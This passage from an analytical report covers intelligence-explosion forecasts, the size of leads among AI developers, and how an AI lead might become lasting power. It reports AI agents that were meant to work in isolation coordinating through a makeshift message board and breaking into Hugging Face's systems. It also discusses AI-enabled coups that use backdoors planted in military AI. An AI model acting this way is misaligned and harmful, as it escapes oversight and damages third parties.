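The group's earlier forecast for AI 2027 used a simpler method. For each step from automated coding to superintelligence, its forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI. They divided this time by the speed-up from AI, which grew along the way. Computing power stayed constant, and each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the simulations in the newer model accelerate at least that sharply.

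The table compares the forecasts.

| Forecast | Definition | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, main version | Years of total progress that fit into one year | Full automation at the start, constant chips | At least 3 years: 57%; at least 10 years: 18% |
| Davidson and Houlden, gradual version | The same | Automation over five years while computing power grows, higher r, more distant limits | At least 3 years: 59%; at least 10 years: 32% |
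| AI 2027 | Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Constant chips, human research time divided by AI's speed-up | Median of about 13 months |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Growing computing power, improving research taste | Under 1 year: 26%; under 3 years: 43% |

To compare the two kinds of result, Davidson and Houlden translate AI 2027's median into about ten years of progress in 13 months. They estimate that their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress, which is fairly close to Lifland's 26% chance of superintelligence within a year. But the starting points differ, and the translation relies on Greenblatt's guesses about how much effective compute improves capabilities. The forecasts also share evidence, since Davidson and Houlden used AI 2027's estimates when they chose the size of the first jump.

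In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time needed to train each new AI model. This lowered the chance of a very fast explosion, so the probabilities in the table would now be somewhat different. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, after seeing early results from a new evaluation. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for sequential steps the forecasting model might have missed. All the new forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

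The update also suggests that reaching full automation could take much less than the five years in Davidson and Houlden's gradual version. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI now makes coding at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He thinks coding would be 20 times as fast when AI can do all of it. If the gain kept doubling at that rate, coding would reach that speed in about 21 months. This estimate relies partly on staff surveys, which METR has criticised, and it covers coding rather than all research.

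The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has so far progressed at 70–90% of the speed predicted in AI 2027. The group is assessing its own scenario, and the estimate covers only the early part, before the intelligence explosion begins.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers more broadly about the feedback loop in the interview study mentioned earlier, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The study covers 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits. The questions included how automation would change the rate of AI progress and whether participants expected an intelligence explosion or were sceptical of parts of the idea.

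Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, while some sceptics said companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be right, so we can't settle the disagreement by deferring to the group closer to the technology.

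The study is also a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through personal recommendations. The interview guide had no question asking for a numerical forecast of the speed, so the results can't confirm or contradict the simulations' percentages. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic.

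### Do detailed models hide guesses?

Some critics think the formality of Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a misleading impression of how much anyone knows. For example, the paper estimates that better learning material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, but gives no reason why it couldn't be 3,000 or three million times. The estimated size of the first jump is based partly on five people's guesses. The simulation draws random values from such ranges, which produces a precise percentage without adding any evidence.

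Davidson replies that the model takes only four lines of code, and that most of the paper explains how he and Houlden chose the inputs. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the forecast changes. He accepts that the estimates of the limits are especially speculative and that their true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation's range. But he thinks they still contain some information, and that an explicit calculation is better than an unexplained overall guess.

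Davidson argues convincingly in his reply that writing the guesses down is useful. One reader noticed that the high estimates for gains beyond human learning totalled 14 orders of magnitude, not 12 as the paper first stated. Davidson then tested a much higher upper limit for those gains, 16 orders of magnitude instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

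The critics are right about the extreme results, because the probability of a very large explosion depends heavily on a number that nobody can estimate well. The result for three years depends less on that number, but it still depends on the first jump, for which there is also little evidence.

The AI Futures Project's revisions are another reason for caution. Its earlier model of when AI would automate coding implicitly assumed that software improvements don't become harder to find. Correcting this and lowering its estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research made the forecast about two years later. The project says improvements to its model changed its views more than new data did.

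METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer model for being too sensitive to one input, which determines whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. Changing this input can move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids the input, but it doesn't separate research taste from coding or forecast what happens after full automation.

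Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Model's forecasts of when automation will arrive more than its forecasts of how fast an explosion would be. He thinks disagreements about how to model the explosion currently matter more than better estimates of the inputs. Randomly varying a simulation's inputs can't capture this uncertainty, because every run uses the same equations.

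## Would the leading developer pull away from its rivals?

When AI progress accelerates, a rival that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. Ord thinks the feedback loop would therefore make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But rivals may be able to copy the leader's improvements, and in 2026 the leading American developers seem to be only a few months apart.

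### How a four-month lead grows

Suppose two developers have equal computing power, and the follower makes the same progress as the leader four months later, without copying anything. If each developer's software level, A, doubled every 4.5 months, the leader's A would always be 2^(4/4.5), or about 1.85, times the follower's.

If progress instead accelerates as in the 17-month example, with λ − β at 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the growth equation gives

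A(t) = (1 − t/19)^(−1/0.39)

Here t is the number of months since the leader reached full automation, and A starts at 1 and becomes infinite in the equation after about 19 months. The follower is four months behind, so the leader's advantage is A(t) divided by A(t − 4). After four months, A is about 1.8 for the leader and 1 for the follower, which is just reaching full automation. After 17 months, when the leader's pace has risen tenfold, A is about 370 for the leader and 20 for the follower, so the leader's software is about 18 times as good.

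The table compares this with steady progress and with the slowing progress that results from an r of 0.73, the low end of the range for computer vision. The figures illustrate the equation and are not forecasts by any of the researchers.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Leader's advantage if progress slows (r = 0.73) | If progress is steady (r = 1) | If progress accelerates (r = 1.39) |
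|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 1.85 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.39 | 1.85 | 5.9 |
| 17 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 18 |

The follower in the last column is still four months behind, but that gap now equals about 19 months of software progress at the recent pace. By Greenblatt's rough conversion, an 18-fold advantage would let the leader run about four times as many copies on the same chips, with each copy thinking a third faster and being about 1.5 standard deviations more able.

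Most of the widening happens late, when the equation is least reliable. If a bottleneck stopped the pace from rising further after a year, the advantage would settle at about 4.3. It would shrink if software reached a plateau that the follower could also reach.

Unequal computing power would make the gap larger. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers at a given software level. In the growth equation, that developer takes 10^λ times as long to make the same progress, which is ten times as long if λ is 1 and about three times if λ is 0.5. Even if two developers automated their research on the same day with the same software, the one with more chips would progress faster from the start.

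### How large are the leads?

No developer has recently kept the lead for long. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

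Developers sometimes overtake each other. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. But a new top model doesn't always change which developer leads. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro.

The next table shows several developers' best scores in spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the gaps in points can be roughly converted into months.

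| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The order of the first four is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of several points. The index also needs public benchmark results, so it can't show which company has the best internal system. Companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, and those models would do the research in a software explosion.

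Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Such models give some idea of how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

The four-month estimate of the lag is lenient towards open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points also corresponds to about six months if scores rise by 15 points a year.

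The true lag may be longer still, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because private tests overstate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside providers to keep their questions private, and some providers' versions perform worse than the original.

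Tests of hacking ability give similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

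The narrowing may not have lasted. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the test. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind across five domains. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

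These results are close to the longer record. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that the leader's closest American rivals are two to three months behind it and the best open and Chinese models are four to eight months behind. In the accelerating example, by the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, a lag of two and a half months has become a ninefold advantage for the leader, and a lag of eight months has become a seventyfold one. An explosion could therefore put one country far ahead of the others while several of its companies stayed fairly close together.

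### Who has the computing power?

A software explosion would run on existing chips, so the owners of those chips and of the best algorithms would control it. Forethought expects it to happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and leading developers. An explosion that also needed better chips would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would give those countries some influence over it.

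In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully make up the difference through better algorithms or copying.

His evidence on how the compute gap has changed is thin. Total compute budgets over time aren't public, so he compares the computing power used in individual training runs, where the Chinese developers have fallen somewhat further behind. He guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same and that this is why the capability gap has too. If he is right, the lags have been steady in recent years partly because shares of the world's chips have been steady, and the lags could change if those shares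 did.

Ho thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Ho is much less certain about the longer term, because Chinese developers can rent foreign computing power or smuggle chips, and China may eventually produce enough of its own.

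The leading developer could widen the gap further by spending its higher revenue on more chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue from coding and similar work at more than $65 billion. CAISI reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as high.

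But a company can also raise money from investors who expect it to catch up. Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Cloutier and colleagues say that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the tasks that earn Anthropic its money. If customers switch to them, the leader's income will fall long before anyone overtakes it technically.

### What would rivals be able to copy?

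Rivals have often caught up by working out what a leader did. Ho's examples include AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team, working from little public information, came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Ho speculatively estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1.

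Part of the benefit comes from knowing that something works, because a developer that has seen a rival succeed can concentrate on one approach instead of trying many. Researchers who change employers take such knowledge with them. But the leaders also gain ideas from the academic literature, and they attract people because they can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Ho adjusts for the cost of living.

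Followers still have to do a lot of their own research. Chinese developers also use most of their computing power for experiments, which suggests that they can't simply copy the leaders' methods. Even a follower that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own.

The most effective shortcut is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

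Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller than the original. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 71.5% on the GPQA science test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. A distilled model may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one.

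These shortcuts help followers stay close to the leader, but copying what the leader has already done isn't enough to overtake it. To do that, a follower needs its own ideas or more computing power. Ho thinks developers with little computing power have a strong incentive to invent efficient methods, as DeepSeek has done. But the leaders can test more ideas, and some of the most valuable improvements work best in very large training runs.

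Theft could close a gap much faster. Someone who stole the parameters of the leader's best model would have the leader's software without training anything. In the example, this would eliminate an 18-fold disadvantage at once. The thief would still lack the leader's chips, so it would fall behind again unless it could keep stealing. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring some automated research to take place on isolated networks, partly to prevent such theft. That would also protect the leader's advantage.

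### Could the leader keep its progress secret?

A leader can make most kinds of copying harder by not releasing its best models. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use or try to reproduce a result they don't know about. The leader would lose sales, but if the model speeds up research enough, it may prefer to use its chips for research instead of serving customers.

AI companies already use new models internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report. In the example, a company that held its models back for four months would be at least four months ahead of anyone who relied on copying its released models.

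If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people might also need to know the company's methods. Today, thousands of employees can spread them by changing jobs or talking to friends at other companies. But millions of AI researchers would produce a huge amount of code and records, and one successful theft could reveal more than any departing employee.

### One explosion or many?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought an explosion could be local, meaning that a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. The project would need little from outside because the AI would be improving itself.

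Hanson thought the leading developer was very unlikely to pull away from its rivals. In his view, capability comes mostly from having many separate pieces of knowledge and useful tools. No single company produces more than a small share of these, so each gains more by trading with others than by working alone. A company would then grow along with the economy around it, even if that economy grew extremely fast.

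The record so far fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Progress in AI has come from many improvements, rivals have reproduced most of the important ones within months, and even the leading developers depend on chips and money from other companies. A small, isolated project therefore seems unlikely to overtake everyone. But Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that does its own research, which nobody has observed yet. In a software explosion, a leader would already own its chips and could get most of its new ideas from its own AI workforce. Hanson's argument would then depend on whether that workforce still needed knowledge, data or tools that only outsiders had.

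In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also expect an intelligence explosion to involve many minds that interact, as people do in a society. They object to the idea of one all-powerful machine mind. Most models in this field also assume a large number of AI researchers, so they are compatible with this view.

However, one company can own many AI systems. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All of these agents ran inside one company. The number of AI systems involved in an explosion is therefore a poor guide to concentration, which depends on how many independent developers have comparable systems and enough chips to run them.

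### Why today's lags may not last

The lags measured in 2026 show how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second lag is harder to estimate because it depends on future computing power, staff and the speed-up from new AI models.

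The time since the leader was at the follower's current level equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level if both progress along the same path. Otherwise the two can be very different. Suppose the leader in the accelerating example automates its research, but the follower, initially four months behind, doesn't and keeps doubling its software every 4.5 months. After 17 months, the leader's software is about 50 times as good as the follower's. A benchmark comparison would show a lag of just under seven months, because the leader was at the follower's level that long ago. But at its own pace, the follower would need another 25 months to reach the leader's current level.

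Something similar happens on a smaller scale whenever the leader makes a sudden jump. AISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on short hacking tasks because it matched models from February 2026. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps.

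The past lags also come from a time when people did most of the research at every company. As AI takes over that work, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers, so unequal computing power could matter more than it does today. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, Ho thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but still small.

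If the pace of progress rose tenfold, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to about 12 days to keep the leader's advantage at 1.85 instead of letting it grow to 18. It could use its own AI researchers to analyse the leader's models and reproduce new methods, which might take them days instead of the months human teams need. The follower would still need access to the leader's models and enough chips to train the resulting model.

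## Could a lead in AI turn into lasting power?

A developer whose software is 18 times as good as its closest rival's has a larger and more able AI workforce. To gain lasting power, it has to turn that workforce's output into something others can't resist or do without, before its rivals catch up. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could make this possible, because they believe the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

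### Military and cyber superiority

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. A state could seek one by using AI to develop new weapons. It would need to build and deploy those weapons before its rivals responded, and to deal with the rivals' nuclear missiles.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects even an early superintelligence to struggle to disable a rival's nuclear missiles. Governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable the missiles physically might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. He also distinguishes being almost certain to win a conflict from winning it with almost no losses. A country that expected to win but might lose several cities could decide not to fight.

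*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state is superior in everything except nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is easier to achieve because it doesn't require overcoming nuclear deterrence.

Cyberattacks don't require new factories, so a software explosion could affect them early. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one. We have some evidence about this route, including AISI's tests and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But breaking into a company is much easier than disabling a country that defends itself with AI only a few months behind the attacker's.

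### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explores this possibility and describes its own conclusions as tentative. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger:

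Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose also that one country produces 60% of world output and initially grows by 6% a year, while all the others trade as a single bloc that produces 40% and initially grows by 4%. The leader's share would reach 69% after ten years and 90% after about fifteen and a half, when its output would take six months to double.

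The argument works only if growth becomes this fast. A growth model from the research organisation RAND suggests that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045. If the United States alone gained this advantage and kept it for 20 years, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41%.

A share of 41% would not be enough, because the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. He also notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is impossible, but the figure works if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3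 to 8:3.)

The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which Davidson considers the most serious obstacle. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In his example, American AI systems teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots then build more robots there. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and presents technology exports as a way to achieve American dominance, but those exports would also help other countries keep up.

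A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed. A head start of months or years in an intelligence explosion might therefore be enough to secure lasting power, unless other countries attacked or blockaded the leader. This is a good reason to doubt that lagging countries will catch up as they did in the past, although they could also use AI to copy faster.

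Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks this would be most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports. A bloc of countries would then hold the power, so it would be much less concentrated than if one country or company held it.

A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Suppose it monopolises advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, the company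 would need between eight and nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible after a software explosion, but he still considers this outcome unlikely.

An economic lead can also fade when the leader reaches the limits of technology and others catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy and keep it after losing its technological lead.

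### Coups from the inside

Power could also shift within a country. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it against existing institutions, for example by persuading key decision-makers. They would need a much better system than everyone else had, and oversight weak enough that colleagues or officials didn't stop them. A small group may briefly have such access while a company's best model is still internal.

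Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways to take over an automated military, including backdoors and instructions that insiders secretly add to its AI systems. The plotters could work for the company that built the systems or already be in government. A company at the technological frontier might even build a new automated army, though it would need factories and have to avoid being noticed.

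Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems and robots took over these jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would need far fewer human supporters. The regime could also last longer, because a ruler can copy an AI system's values unchanged, while people may change their minds or die.

Turning a lead in AI into lasting power would require AI that can run a state, enough robots to use force, and reliable obedience. Today's systems sometimes ignore instructions, so a ruler who relied on them could lose control too. The people being replaced would also have to hand over their work, which gives them a chance to object. But they might hand it over gradually to save money, without anyone deciding to give one person total control.

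Rulers have historically depended on supporters, but we have no data on whether AI could replace those supporters. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do so only in the longer run, so it may take much longer than the intelligence explosion.

### Does it matter which kind of explosion happens?

Forethought argues that an explosion driven by software alone would concentrate power more than one that also needed better chips or more factories. The table compares the three kinds. Its probabilities are Forethought's rough estimates of how likely progress is to accelerate, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation.

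| What AI improves | Longest wait | Chance of acceleration | Who has influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models, for months | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Making a stock of new chips, for many months | About 75% | Also the companies and countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines |
| The full supply chain | Building new chip factories, for years | About 90% | Also countries with strong industry, such as China and the Gulf states |

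People arguably have less power over a process that doesn't need them. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, it could stop an intelligence explosion that required new ones, but in a software explosion the leader could carry on with the chips it already had.

However, the leader first has to get its chips from suppliers. If its computing power has been tripling every year, two-thirds of it comes from chips added in the past year. Suppliers therefore have great influence just before a software explosion, but they may not know one is about to begin. They would regain some influence if software progress slowed after a few orders of magnitude and the leader needed more chips to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues' description of chips as a currency of power fits both situations.

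Forethought's comparison is also mostly about who controls the explosion, not who can use its results. A leader that wants new weapons or a larger economy needs materials, factories and energy, even if it needed none of them to improve its software. A software explosion is therefore less likely to produce lasting power than you would expect from how few actors control it.

An explosion across the full supply chain would involve more countries at the start than a software explosion would, but power could still become concentrated in fewer of them later. Forethought estimates it could increase effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, compared with 12 for software alone. It would also produce the accelerating industrial growth that Davidson thinks could let one bloc outgrow everyone else. We know where most chips and factories are today, but claims about the later effect on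 power still rest on argument.

### Experiments and factories take time

AI can design a weapon or a robot much faster than people can test and build it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a roughly 1,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would bring more than a century of technological progress if thinking were the only constraint. It raises the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, but the extra factor of ten is an assumption.

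The essay gives good reasons to think the delays might be manageable. AI researchers could plan experiments better, replace some of them with simulations and get more out of old data. It also says that average progress could be very fast even if some fields hardly moved, because mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. Fast average progress is less helpful to a leader who wants military power, since better mathematics can't replace a missile test or a new factory.

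Chan and colleagues add that specialised materials need supply chains and new technologies may need official approval. Companies know how long these steps take today, but not how much an AI workforce could shorten them.

### Rivals could act first

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage a rival's AI project if they expected it to threaten their survival. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state could begin with cyberattacks on training runs or covert damage to data centres and, if those failed, threaten missile strikes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

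Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and assigns each a probability, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. This makes

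0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about 25% for the whole sequence. These are personal judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher or lower, the result would be 39% or 15%.

Delaying American progress by six months could be enough for China to catch up, because its models are about four to eight months behind. Data centres are also large and easy to attack, at least until companies bury them or spread training over many sites. But China might not attack if it expected to catch up anyway, and it would be hard to say when American progress had become intolerable. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, which is a reason to doubt that one would bomb another's data centres.

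Even if deterrence prevents a concentration of power, it might do so only by creating a serious risk of war. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents, develop ways to verify agreements and run war games.

### Defence and institutions

A lead in AI is less useful if the new technologies make defence easier, because a country could then protect itself with somewhat worse AI than the attacker's. Chan and colleagues think such defensive technologies could even make the world more stable.

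The balance between attack and defence varies by field. In cyberspace, AI can speed up both, though defenders may have to wait for people to approve and install patches. An engineered virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says drone swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against. These examples are some evidence about present technologies, but not about weapons that don't exist yet.

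Laws and public institutions could also limit how a leader uses its advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to obey the law, publishing the rules that govern their behaviour, and giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge abuses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

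Such safeguards can take years to establish. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, leaving leaders far less time to think. Safeguards can also backfire. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could apply it to every company except its favourite. No country has tested these measures during anything like an intelligence explosion.

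### Why concentration is so hard to measure

Researchers can estimate the speed of an intelligence explosion and, more roughly, its scale. They can also gauge concentration by counting chips and measuring how far one developer trails another. These figures show who has the capability, but not what its owner could make other people do.

How much power a lead in capability brings depends on how it is used and how others respond. The same 18-fold software advantage might decide a cyber conflict, make little difference against nuclear weapons, and earn large profits only if customers couldn't buy something similar elsewhere. Neither a benchmark nor the growth equation can predict how others will respond.

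Companies and governments could measure some of the useful facts. Companies could report how many people can use their unreleased models, who checks what those people do, and how long they keep models internal. Governments could record which military and administrative jobs depend on a single company's AI. Outsiders can't collect most of this information, and the organisations that have it may be the ones with the most reason to hide how much power they hold.

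## Why can the extreme outcomes not be ruled out, and what follows?

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of a company's AI research, so any claim about what would happen next is an extrapolation. The case for taking even very fast and very large explosions seriously starts from how little we know, and has six steps drawn from several authors. An extreme outcome here means at least ten years of progress in one year, counting software and hardware together.

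1. Progress keeps accelerating after full automation only if r is above 1, and the data fit values on both sides of 1.
2. Near that threshold, small differences in r lead to very different outcomes.
3. The data come from a time of slower growth and rising computing power, so they may not apply to an explosion.
4. Even perfect data on past returns could not show whether growth will explode.
5. AI companies hold the most useful data and publish little of it.
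6. Nobody can therefore be almost certain of a model that makes extreme outcomes impossible, so these outcomes keep a probability that is too high to ignore.

### How well do the premises hold up?

The data are consistent with r being above or below the threshold of 1. Most of the intervals for r include 1, and for language models, two ways of measuring research effort give estimates of 1.89 and 0.96. This uncertainty matters more for extreme outcomes than for moderate ones, which depend mostly on the size of the first jump.

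The next table shows how sensitive the growth equation is to r near the threshold. The other assumptions are the same as in the 17-month example (a λ of 1.40 and a first doubling of 4.5 months).

| r | Improvement in software after three years | Pace after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64-fold | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 256-fold | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 7,000-fold | 3 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 30 months | infinite |

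No existing method can measure r to within 0.1. Ord says all the feedback loops he studies have this problem, because their behaviour near the threshold depends on very fine differences and our measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. The last row also shows that the equation stops being useful within three years at ordinary values of r.

The third premise is true, but it supports extreme outcomes less than it seems to. As Chan and colleagues note, growth in computing power makes r look higher than it is. Other errors make it look lower, but we shouldn't assume that unfamiliar conditions are as likely to help an explosion as to hinder it.

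Ord's result about finite data is the most general of the premises. The time software takes to reach any level is the sum of the times for all the small improvements along the way:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's A upwards

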